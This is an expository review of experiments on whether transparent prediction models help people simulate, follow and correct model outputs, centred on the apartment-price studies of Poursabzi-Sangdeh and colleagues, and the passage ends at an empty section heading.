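# Whether transparent models help people understand, predict and correct decisions

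## Transparent models and how their help to people is measured

A prediction model is a rule for turning facts about a case, called features, into an estimate of something not yet known, such as whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month, what a flat will sell for, or whether a defendant will turn up in court. Usually a computer fits the rule to past cases with known outcomes, and people then apply it to new ones. A model is transparent if its full calculation is simple enough to show to the person using it, and opaque if that person gets only the inputs and the prediction. Papers also call transparent models interpretable, clear, white-box or glass-box, and opaque ones black-box.

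Doctors, lenders and judges use models whose output they are often free to reject. Part of the case for transparent models in high-stakes decisions is that people will understand them, foresee their predictions and catch their mistakes. These are claims about how people behave, so experiments can test them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues noted in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) that earlier research had produced very little evidence that people understand transparent models better, follow them more closely when they should, or catch more of their mistakes, so they ran their own experiments.

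### What a transparent model looks like

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A model that predicts length of hospital stay might start at two days and add half a day for each medicine the patient takes. An additive model also sums one contribution per feature, but each contribution may follow a curve, so age could add nothing up to 60 and increasing amounts after that. A points score is a linear model with small whole-number weights and usually a cut-off, simple enough to work out on paper or even memorise. A rule set is a list of if-then statements, such as "if the patient lives alone and takes more than ten medicines, arrange a visit". A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction.

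A model in any of these forms may still be unreadable. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) remark in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* that a person is unlikely to find a decision tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five. Opacity also depends on the user as well as the mathematics. A large neural network is opaque to nearly everyone, and so is a four-line formula if the vendor keeps it secret.

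Developers who want to keep an opaque model can add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the prediction. Two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, score how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction. They might show, for example, that a patient's earlier admissions mattered most. This resembles a line from a points score, but post-hoc methods only approximate the model's calculation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these methods can disagree with one another and misstate what drives the prediction.

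### A readmission score and a nurse

Suppose a hospital uses a score to choose which discharged patients get a follow-up call. The score gives 2 points for each admission in the past year and 1 point for being over 75, and it flags anyone who reaches 4 points. A nurse has the scoring card.

A nurse can easily compute the score from the card. An 80-year-old with one earlier admission has 3 points and is not flagged, while a 60-year-old with two has 4 points and is. In what researchers call simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given case, and the experimenter compares the prediction with the real output. With an opaque model, the nurse could only extrapolate from earlier outputs. The nurse could also work out from the card that age never changes who gets a call, since one admission plus old age comes to only 3 points and two admissions reach 4 without the age point. A nurse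 who noticed this could tell the hospital that the age line in its score is useless.

Researchers measure separately whether people follow the model. Suppose the 60-year-old looks well and the nurse thinks the patient is a poor candidate for a call. If the score predicts readmission better than nurses' impressions do, the nurse should usually follow the score anyway. When a model outputs a number, researchers measure following by the deviation, which is the distance between the model's prediction and the person's final prediction. If the model predicts a stay of six days and the nurse writes down eight, the deviation is two days. A small deviation is good when the model's prediction is accurate and bad when it is far off, so the deviation is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the prediction was.

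Now suppose the nurse knows that both earlier admissions were planned, as two stages of one operation. The score includes the number of admissions but not the reasons for them, so the nurse has grounds to override it, replacing its output with her own decision. Decision researchers call this the broken leg problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues retell an anecdote in which a model predicts weekly cinema attendance very well, but anyone who knows that a person has a broken femur and a full-length cast should ignore the prediction for that person.

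Transparency should help people correct for "broken legs", relevant facts that a model leaves out, by showing which facts the model already uses. Before the nurse adjusts the score for planned admissions, she needs to know that it doesn't already account for them. She can check this on the card. With an opaque model she can't tell, and she may adjust for them twice.

Broken-leg cases also occur in practice. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) starts from the observation that algorithms often predict better than people, even though people often have more information. In its experiments, which included diagnosing collapsed lungs from X-rays, people did not beat the algorithms on average, but they did beat the best available algorithm on particular groups of cases that the researchers could identify in advance.

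Experimenters rarely know what private information a participant has, so many measure error detection instead. They include cases the model gets badly wrong and check whether people move away from its prediction in the right direction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a person can pass this test without understanding why the model erred.

A person can check a model's calculation without detecting that its prediction is wrong. Narayanan and colleagues distinguish verification, where a person checks that an output agrees with the input and the stated rule, from safety, where the explanation and knowledge of the world help a person see that the system is about to make a mistake. A nurse who confirms that two admissions make 4 points has verified the flag but learned nothing about whether the patient will come back. Narayanan and colleagues tested verification because it is simpler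 to study, but they say that researchers ultimately care about tasks like safety.

### Four outcomes, and when overriding pays

When a model advises a person on a yes-or-no decision, there are four possible outcomes, because the model can be right or wrong and the person can follow or override it. Following correct advice and overriding wrong advice both lead to a correct decision. Following wrong advice is over-reliance if the person could have done better. Overriding correct advice leads to a wrong decision.

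Overriding a model's outputs improves accuracy only when more than half of the overridden outputs are wrong. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and its user overrides 20 outputs. If 10 of those were correct, the user spoils 10 decisions and fixes 10, so the total stays at 80. If 12 of the 20 were wrong, the total rises to 84. A user who picked 20 outputs at random would override about 4 errors and 16 correct answers, and the total would fall to 68. Improving on the model gets harder as models become more accurate, because a model that is right in 95 of 100 cases leaves only 5 errors to find.

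This rule works only for yes-or-no decisions, since replacing a wrong number can produce a worse one. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed readmission does far more harm than a needless phone call, the nurse can sensibly add calls on weaker evidence than the rule requires.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four outcomes in an experiment where 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced. An opaque AI system advised them, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. The table gives each outcome as a share of all decisions.

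| | Person followed | Person overrode |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | 54.2%, correct decision | 20.8%, correct advice spoiled |
| **Advice wrong** | 15.3%, error let through | 9.7%, error repaired |

Participants got about 64% of the cars right, but would have got 75% right if they had accepted every piece of advice. They rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, about 39% of the time compared with 28%. But right advice was three times as common, so less than a third of the advice they rejected was wrong.

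Bail decisions show the same pattern outside the laboratory. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The evidence suggests that they did better because they were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

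Field evidence from a hotline for reports of child maltreatment is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a risk tool when the score on the screen was an incorrect estimate of risk, even though overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. So experienced people can tell some bad outputs from good ones in real work. Even so, their overrides may not improve decisions overall. As with the used cars, people can reject wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones and still do worse than if they had accepted them all.

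How often people follow a model is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only its errors but 33.3% if they override only its correct outputs, even though they follow it equally often in both cases.

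Final accuracy can mislead as well, because people who agree more often with advice that is usually right become more accurate even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. In the used-car experiment, accuracy was 61.8% among people who saw only the AI's overall verdict and 66.9% among those who also saw explanations and separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. But the second group overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice, against 43.8% for the first. Their higher accuracy came mostly from agreeing more often with the AI, whose advice was right three times in four.

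Agreement with a model is also ambiguous because the person may have held the same view beforehand. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer, saw the advice, and could then revise. This design lets researchers count how often people abandon a wrong answer for right advice and how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice. It also changes the task, since people who have already committed to an answer may read the advice differently from those who see it at the outset.

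### Why ratings are not enough

The easiest way to evaluate a model is to ask people whether they understand or trust it. Most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected such ratings alongside behavioural measures. But trust can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. People may trust a system because it agrees with them, or have to rely on one they distrust.

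Satisfaction is little better as a measure of whether explanations help. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for fictional Americans to start claiming Social Security, the public pension. Everyone saw the correct answers during practice. One group also received useful explanations, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Another received empty explanations, which restated that the best age brings the most benefits, and a third received none. In a later test without help, people were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, yet those two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations. Some other ratings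 were related to test scores, as people who felt the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors. But those ratings were more closely related to how well people had done than to which explanation they had received.

People's ratings of their understanding can also differ from their ability to predict a model's decisions. Baer and colleagues had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify curves, using heat maps that marked the part of each curve behind the decision. Participants shown fully correct heat maps averaged 69%, compared with 50% for guessing, but some did very well while others stayed near chance. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy only among participants shown fully correct heat maps, not among those whose heat maps were partly wrong. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using, so accurate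 prediction may not show understanding.

A good simulation score does not show that someone will make good decisions with the model. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that neither ratings nor tests of people's understanding of an AI system are good predictors of how well people and the system perform together. They recommended measuring that joint performance directly.

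### Holding the predictions fixed

If one hospital gives its nurses the points card, another gives its nurses an opaque model, and the nurses with the card make better decisions, the card's readability may be the reason. But the card may also have made better predictions, or the first hospital may have had easier patients or more experienced nurses.

A clean test rules out those alternatives by assigning people to groups at random, giving every group the same cases and predictions, and varying only what each group can see of the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their experiments on apartment prices, so any difference in behaviour between the groups could come only from how they presented the model. They argue that nobody can set or measure interpretability directly. An experimenter can instead change the number of features or the visibility of the weights, then measure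 how well people simulate the model, how closely they follow its predictions and how well they detect its errors. Each of these measures may respond differently.

When a person decides better after seeing a prediction and its explanation, the prediction alone may have caused the improvement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that reveals the two in stages within a single decision, so that the researchers can separate their effects.

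A test that holds predictions fixed isolates how the display affects people. Outside the laboratory, though, a transparent model and an opaque one will seldom give identical outputs, so a hospital choosing between them also has to weigh any difference in accuracy.

Detecting a small effect also takes many participants. The used-car experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.7 percentage points in accuracy between its two main kinds of display. Mishra and colleagues observed a difference of 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. They treat this result as a limit on how large the effect could be, not as proof that there is none.

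## Guessing and following an apartment-price model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built two formulas for apartment prices that gave matching predictions, so they could change what people saw of the model while keeping its predictions fixed. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in all and preregistered them, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. The first three experiments, with 1,250, 750 and 1,000 people, tested how well participants could guess the model's predictions and how closely they followed those predictions. The fourth, with 800, was about the model's mistakes.

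Participants were workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan. The sales took place from 2013 to 2015 and were listed on the property website StreetEasy. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, distance to the subway and distance to a school.

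### Two formulas, one prediction

The smaller model used only bathrooms and floor area, the two most predictive features. Its whole calculation fits on one line:

predicted price = \$350,000 × bathrooms + \$1,000 × square feet − \$260,000

The model predicts a price of \$840,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet. The screen rounded every prediction to the nearest \$100,000, so participants saw \$800,000.

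For the larger model, the researchers kept those three numbers and fitted weights only for the other six features. Judging from the predictions that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published, this model added \$90,000 per bedroom, \$100,000 per mile from the subway and \$100,000 per mile from a school. It subtracted \$25,000 per room, \$200 per day on the market and \$110 per dollar of maintenance fee. For the 750-square-foot apartment, these extra terms lower the prediction to \$768,930, which also rounds to \$800,000.

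The two models were about equally accurate, each explaining 82% of the variation in prices. For the ordinary apartments, the researchers used only cases where the two models' rounded predictions agreed. They also chose apartments with a typical spread of model errors, from about \$500,000 too low to \$300,000 too high. The practice apartments had the same spread as the test apartments, so practice gave a fair picture of the model's accuracy.

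In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about 250 people to each of five groups. Four groups had a model, which used either two or eight features and was either transparent or opaque. People with a transparent model saw its weights and read a plain-English account of the calculation, while those with an opaque model saw the same predictions without the weights. Before starting, participants had to say correctly how many features their model used.

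The fifth group had no model, so the researchers could test whether having a model helped at all, as well as compare the four displays with one another.

Participants first practiced on ten apartments. Those with a model saw its prediction, gave their own estimate and then learned the sale price. The test used twelve new apartments, without sale prices. For each one, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, rated their confidence in it and then estimated the price themselves. The results below come from the first ten test apartments, which were ordinary. The last two were unusual, and the model overpriced them.

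### Guessing the model's output

The researchers expected people to simulate the transparent two-feature model best and to follow it more closely than the opaque eight-feature model. Only the first expectation proved correct. The table gives average results for the first experiment, in which the average apartment sold for about \$1.2 million.

| Display | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Deviation of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate of the price |
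|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent, two features | \$132,000 | \$155,000 | \$233,000 |
| Transparent, eight features | \$261,000 | \$164,000 | \$248,000 |
| Opaque, two features | \$206,000 | \$144,000 | \$232,000 |
| Opaque, eight features | \$239,000 | \$151,000 | \$234,000 |
| No model | – | – | \$331,000 |

When the model used two features, people who could see its weights guessed its output much better than people who couldn't. This advantage disappeared when the model used eight features. People who saw the weights for all eight had the largest average error of any group, although they had all the information they needed to calculate the prediction exactly.

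That last result calls for caution because the researchers looked for it only after seeing the data. They also compared the transparent eight-feature group with the other three groups combined. Those three include the transparent two-feature group, which did very well, so the test doesn't establish that showing eight weights is worse than showing none. It is safer to conclude that showing the weights helped a lot when there were two and did not help when there were eight.

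Even the best group was off by \$132,000 on average. Somebody who worked out the two-feature formula exactly would have been off only by the rounding, which is never more than \$50,000. The larger error suggests that many participants made a rough guess instead of doing the multiplication and addition, even though the formula was simple enough to use.

The participants also had the weights in front of them while they guessed, so the task did not test what they had learned about the model. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes a house-price study in which participants first estimated prices with an AI's prediction and an explanation on the screen. In a second round, they saw only the facts about each house and gave both their own estimate and the price they thought the AI would predict. They could do well in that round only if they remembered something about how the AI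 behaves.

### Following the model and copying it

Being able to guess the model's output did not make people follow it more closely. The final estimates of participants with the transparent two-feature model differed from its predictions by \$155,000 on average, compared with \$151,000 for participants with the opaque eight-feature model. This difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of \$50,000.

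The models in this planned comparison differ in both transparency and number of features, but the full results allow a comparison of transparency alone. In the first experiment, the price guesses of people with transparent models were about \$12,000 further from the model's predictions than those of people with opaque models. The difference was statistically significant but only about 1% of the average price.

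Participants would have guessed more accurately if they had followed the model more closely. The two-feature model's average error on the ten ordinary apartments works out at about \$178,000 before rounding. People who had a model were off by \$232,000 to \$248,000, and people without one by \$331,000. Having a model therefore gave participants about 54% to 65% of the improvement they could have had by copying its predictions.

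Participants had some chance to find this out during practice, when the screen showed the model's prediction, their own estimate and the sale price together after each of ten apartments. But ten apartments is a small sample, and the model was sometimes off by hundreds of thousands of dollars. A participant whose adjustment happened to help on a few apartments could easily have concluded that adjusting was a good idea.

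The display made little difference to accuracy. The best and worst of the four model groups were \$16,000 apart, or about 1% of the average price. In a later check, the researchers found that the transparent eight-feature group did slightly worse than the other three combined. Those three were nearly equal in accuracy, and all four groups did far better than people without a model.

People rated their confidence in the prediction a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, with the transparent two-feature model than with the opaque eight-feature one. But people who reported more confidence did not follow the model's predictions more closely.

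### The same task at ordinary American prices

New York prices are high, and participants from elsewhere may have found them hard to judge. For the second experiment, the researchers divided the prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them close to typical American levels, and adjusted the models to match. A bathroom now added \$35,000. The experiment used 750 new participants and the same procedure, except for the description of the neighbourhood.

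The results were very similar. When people guessed the model's output, they were off by an average of \$12,000 with the transparent two-feature model, \$26,000 with the transparent eight-feature model, \$20,000 with the opaque two-feature model and \$22,000 with the opaque eight-feature model. Their final estimates differed from the model's predictions by an average of \$16,000 in the transparent eight-feature group and \$14,000 in each of the other groups. Again, the transparent two-feature and opaque eight-feature groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model.

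Participants' own estimates were off by \$22,000 to \$26,000 with a model and by \$31,000 without one. Among the groups with a model, the one given the transparent eight-feature model was again the least accurate, by up to \$4,000, or about 3% of the average price of \$120,000. That gap is small, but it reappeared in a new sample, so it is less likely to be due to chance. The difference in stated confidence did not reappear, so the first experiment gives only weak evidence that a simple transparent model makes people feel more confident.

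### Weight of advice

A small deviation from the model may mean only that a person had nearly the same number in mind all along. When researchers collect an estimate before the advice as well as after it, they can calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

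Suppose somebody first values an apartment at \$700,000, sees a prediction of \$1,000,000 and settles on \$850,000. They have moved \$150,000 of a possible \$300,000, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if they kept their first estimate and 1 if they adopted the prediction. If the first estimate equals the prediction, the calculation would divide by zero, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left those cases out.

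The vertical bars remove minus signs, so the formula doesn't show whether a person moved toward the advice or away from it. If the person in the example had dropped to \$550,000 after seeing the prediction, away from the advice, the formula would still give 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula without the bars, so the same move counts as −0.5.

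A mean weight may also suggest that everyone blends their own view with the advice when some people are choosing one or the other, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains. The mean would be 0.6 if six people in ten copied the model and four ignored it, or if all ten moved three-fifths of the way toward the model's prediction.

Before the third experiment, the researchers tried a version in which people estimated a price, saw the model and its prediction, revised their estimate and went on to the next apartment. This version had an unexpected problem, because participants with the transparent two-feature model started giving first estimates close to the model's predictions before seeing them. They had probably learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot from earlier apartments and begun to use them.

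This complicated the measurement of weight of advice, because the first estimates were no longer independent of the model. But it is also one of the more encouraging findings for transparent models, because people seem to have learned a usable pricing rule from the display without anyone asking them to. Measuring only how far people change their estimates after seeing a prediction would miss that benefit.

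In the final design, 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before seeing any model. Then, for each apartment, they saw their first estimate and the model's prediction and gave a final estimate. The mean weight of advice was 0.64 for both transparent models, 0.55 for the opaque two-feature model and 0.60 for the opaque eight-feature model. The planned comparison, between the transparent two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature model, again showed no significant difference.

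Comparing all the transparent displays with all the opaque ones, however, shows that people gave significantly more weight to the transparent models and that their final estimates were about \$13,000 closer to the predictions. In the first experiment, the difference was similar in size but in the opposite direction. The three experiments therefore show that transparency had small effects on how closely people followed the model, and that these effects changed direction when the procedure changed.

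The reason for the change is unclear because the first and third experiments differed in several ways. People in the first may have judged the model by its record on ten practice apartments. In the third, people practiced on three apartments without the model, so seeing a sensible-looking calculation may have influenced them more. The researchers did not test this explanation.

All these groups took a lot of advice compared with people in other research. Bailey and colleagues combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. The apartment participants moved 55% to 64% of the way, so reluctance to listen to a model was not the main obstacle. Moving halfway is sensible when two independent estimates are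 about equally good, but this model was much more accurate than unaided participants, so people could move more than halfway towards its estimate and still not move far enough.

The third experiment also included a group that saw the opaque eight-feature display with the label "Human Expert" in place of "Model". The weight of advice was 0.61 with that label and 0.60 without it, which was not a significant difference. This comparison showed no sign of algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm even when it predicts better than the person does. Earlier work by the psychologist Jennifer Logg had found that people who know nothing about the quality of advice follow it more closely when it seems to come from an algorithm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that their participants behaved differently because they gained experience with the adviser over twelve apartments.

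### Limits of the apartment experiments

The participants were laypeople who used one kind of model, for one kind of judgement, in a single short session. An estate agent who used the same formula every day might memorise it within a week and learn where it tends to go wrong. The researchers could measure how far participants moved from a prediction, but they had no record of the reasoning behind it because they did not interview participants or ask them to think aloud.

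Participants received a flat fee of \$2.50 in the first two experiments and \$1.50 in the third, regardless of accuracy, so they had little financial reason to multiply and add eight numbers for each apartment. A lender or a doctor with more at stake might make the effort.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue more generally that an experimenter can call people's decisions flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best response, including how their answers would be scored. Of the 39 studies they examined that drew such conclusions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

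The objection affects some of the apartment results more than others. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can still show that a display changed what people did, so the comparisons between groups stand. Participants would also still have been more accurate if they had copied the model. But they were not necessarily irrational not to copy it, since they had seen only ten practice cases and had no scoring rule.

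The eight-feature model may have been unusually confusing for its kind. It subtracted \$25,000 for every additional room. This makes more sense with the other features held constant, because an extra room within the same floor area means smaller rooms. Participants who did not see this, and expected larger homes to cost more, may have thought the weight was a mistake and trusted the model less. The model also added to the price for being far from the subway, which looks just as odd, but this changed the price by less than \$25,000 over the distances in the study.

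*Comparables XAI* (2026) suggests that people do react to weights in this way. Participants estimated house prices, salaries and energy use using several kinds of explanation, including linear weights. Some of the less technical participants struggled to understand the weights. One objected to the weight on education in a salary prediction, arguing that a degree should hardly matter after 25 years of work.

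The way the researchers made the two models agree may have worsened the oddities. An ordinary regression fits all the weights together. Here the researchers fixed the weights for bathrooms and floor area first, then fitted the other six to what was left over. If they had fitted the model freely, or removed weights that looked wrong, it might have been easier to understand and its predictions easier to guess. The results for the transparent eight-feature display are therefore weaker evidence about eight-feature models in general than the large samples might suggest.

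People with the two-feature model had a different reason for doubt. They could see six facts about each apartment that the model did not use, and adjusting for relevant information that a model leaves out is often sensible. In this case, adding the extra facts to the formula barely changed its accuracy, but nobody told the participants that. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people might have viewed the two-feature model differently if they had known.

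## Noticing when the apartment-price model is wrong

Participants would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model, but copying also means repeating its worst mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing the model's calculation helps people notice those mistakes. The model badly overpriced the last two apartments in each of their first three experiments. In two of the three, people with a transparent model did worse on these apartments than people with an opaque one. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they ran the fourth experiment to find out why this happened.

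### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The mistake comes from the model's weight on bathrooms. Each bathroom adds \$350,000 to the predicted price, as much as 350 extra square feet. This works fairly well for ordinary apartments, because homes with more bathrooms also tend to be larger. Among the 20 ordinary apartments in the first experiment, every one with two bathrooms had at least two bedrooms and at least 1,140 square feet. But neither the two-feature nor the eight-feature formula accounts for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so a second or third bathroom adds the full \$350,000 even in a tiny apartment.

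The researchers wanted a real apartment on which both models made the same large mistake. Their data contained none, so they used two apartments with different drawbacks. Apartment 11 was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at \$1,190,000 and the eight-feature model at \$1,099,550, shown on screen as \$1.2 million and \$1.1 million. It had sold for \$649,000. One of the practice apartments also had one bedroom and 750 square feet, but only one bathroom, and it had sold for \$849,000. An attentive participant therefore had some reason to doubt that a second bathroom was worth \$350,000.

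The researchers invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Anybody with the transparent two-feature model could have worked out its price:

3 × \$350,000 + 726 × \$1,000 − \$260,000 = \$1,516,000

With one bathroom, the same apartment would be priced at \$816,000, so the two extra bathrooms nearly double the price. The eight-feature model predicts \$1,475,960 for the three-bathroom apartment, and the screen showed both models' predictions as \$1.5 million.

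Apartment 12 therefore allowed a fair comparison of all four displays, but it had no sale price. The researchers were confident that \$1.5 million was too high for such a cramped home, but they could measure only how far people's estimates were from that figure. For apartment 11 they could measure how far estimates were from the true price, but they could not compare the two-feature model with the eight-feature model because the models' predictions differed.

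Both apartments always came at the end because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. An earlier mistake could have changed how they treated the ordinary apartments.

The researchers thought transparency would help, but for the first experiment they registered only the hypothesis that the groups would differ. They saw an argument for each direction. Someone who understands a model may be better able to correct it, but may also follow it more closely because its prediction makes sense to them.

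### Who stayed close to the wrong price

The table gives the average final estimates for apartment 12 in the first two experiments. In the second, the researchers divided all prices by ten.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | \$1.5 million | about \$150,000 |
| Transparent, two features | \$1.48 million | \$146,000 |
| Transparent, eight features | \$1.38 million | \$136,000 |
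| Opaque, two features | \$1.36 million | \$132,000 |
| Opaque, eight features | \$1.25 million | \$122,000 |

In both experiments, people with transparent models stayed significantly closer to the inflated price than people with opaque models. The gap was about \$125,000 in the first experiment and \$14,000 in the second, or roughly 9% of the model's prediction each time. Before the second experiment, the researchers registered the prediction that transparency would make people worse at correcting the mistake, so the second experiment was a proper test of that prediction.

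People with the transparent two-feature model hardly corrected the price, even though their screens showed all the information they needed to find the fault. They could see that each bathroom added \$350,000, that the number of bedrooms played no part in the calculation, and that this apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom. Knowing what the model left out did not help them adjust for it, though such knowledge is supposed to help.

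For apartment 11, people with transparent and opaque models did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction, although the difference in the second experiment was close to significant (p = 0.069). But in both experiments, people with transparent models ended up significantly further from the true sale price. Both findings can hold because the first measure ignores direction. Someone who sees a prediction of \$1.2 million and answers \$1.3 million has moved as far from the model as someone who answers \$1.1 million, but is \$200,000 further from the sale price.

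On apartment 11, the four groups with a model, taken together, estimated the sale price more accurately than the model did but less accurately than people who had no model. On ordinary apartments, having a model had made people much more accurate. Everyone with a model saw its inflated prediction for apartment 11 before answering, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have already seen.

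In a parallel from medicine, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far people shifted their assessments towards an AI system's advice in computational pathology, the use of software to analyse tissue samples. They moved about halfway on average, and further under time pressure. They shifted towards the advice whether it would improve or worsen their own assessment, which suggests that they were not separating good advice from bad very well.

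### No harm in the third experiment

In the third experiment, transparency did no detectable harm. People with transparent models and people with opaque ones did not differ significantly on apartment 11 (p = 0.34) or apartment 12 (p = 0.85), with about 400 people in each group.

In the third experiment, participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw any model, and those estimates were on the screen when they gave their final ones. They did not have to guess what the model would predict, and the practice round did not include the model. Any of these changes might have removed the harm, so the experiment provides some evidence about the cause but does not establish it.

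### Overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two causes that could have worked together. The first is information overload, in which people miss important details because too much is on display. A transparent display adds weights, multiplications and a sum to the facts about the apartment. People who attend to the arithmetic may fail to notice that the apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom, and so have no particular reason to doubt the price. The researchers mean a problem of visual attention, not the strain of holding many things in memory.

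Overload would also explain the result of the third experiment. Participants looked at every apartment and priced it before they saw the weights, so they had a chance to notice the odd ones without distraction.

The second proposed cause is that participants anchored on their own guesses of the model's output. In the first two experiments, their guess was still on the screen when they gave their final estimate. People with the transparent two-feature model guessed its output well. For apartment 12, a good guess is close to \$1.5 million, so the better they understood the model, the higher the number they saw.

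People with opaque models apparently assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the strange layout, so their guesses of its prediction were too low. As a result, they were looking at a more reasonable number when they priced the apartment. In the third experiment, everyone was instead looking at an estimate they had made before seeing any model, so the type of display could not have influenced that estimate.

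The ranking of the groups fits anchoring better than overload. In both experiments, people who saw eight weights corrected the model's price more than people who saw two, whereas overload from detail alone would predict the opposite. The transparent two-feature group, who were the best at guessing the model's output, corrected its price least. This evidence is only suggestive, because the effect of the number of features on apartment 12 was not significant in the first experiment and only just significant in the second.

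### A warning on unusual apartments

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step. The harm should have disappeared if it came entirely from people anchoring on their own guesses. The researchers paid 800 new participants a flat \$1 each and used only the two-feature model. They showed its weights to half of the participants.

Within each half, the researchers randomly chose about half the participants to see a warning for the unusual apartments. These participants saw a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and another line with a request to consider this when making their predictions.

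Participants practiced on five apartments and then priced eight more, of which the first five were ordinary. The last three were the 726-square-foot apartment from the earlier experiments, an ordinary one-bedroom apartment, and a second invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The ordinary one always came between the two odd ones, whose order varied at random. For the 350-square-foot apartment, the model's calculation is \$1,050,000 + \$350,000 − \$260,000, or \$1,140,000.

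| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction before rounding | \$1.52 million | \$1.14 million |
| Transparent, no warning | \$1.43 million | \$1.03 million |
| Opaque, no warning | \$1.32 million | \$0.92 million |
| Transparent, with warning | \$1.27 million | \$0.89 million |
| Opaque, with warning | \$1.27 million | \$0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the weights once again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who did not, by about \$110,000 per apartment. Both differences were statistically significant. The harm had appeared in three separate samples. Nobody in the third had guessed the model's output, so anchoring on such guesses cannot fully explain the harm, though it may have added to it in the first two experiments.

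The warning significantly lowered estimates for both apartments. It also eliminated the gap between the transparent and opaque displays for the larger apartment and reduced it to \$50,000 for the smaller one. The remaining gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the warning drew attention to information that people had missed because of overload.

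That conclusion is firmer for the 726-square-foot apartment than for the 350-square-foot one. The researchers tested the gap separately among people with and without the warning. Finding a significant gap in only one group does not establish that the gap shrank. A rough calculation from the published averages and test results suggests that it did shrink for the larger apartment, where the reduction was about two and a half times its standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty. For the smaller apartment, the reduction was less than one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

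The warning made the results for the two displays more similar, but people in both groups probably still did not lower their estimates enough. Neither apartment had a sale price, but the experiments included some real apartments of similar size. Three one-bedroom apartments of 750 to 788 square feet had sold for \$649,000, \$849,000 and \$1.17 million. Participants who saw the warning still valued the invented one-bedroom, which was slightly smaller, at \$1.27 million on average. Seven real apartments of 532 to 550 square feet had sold for between \$455,000 and \$824,000, and even the best group valued the 350-square-foot apartment at \$840,000. Its extra bathrooms may add some value, but it is hard to believe they add that much in so small a space.

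### Is overload the right explanation?

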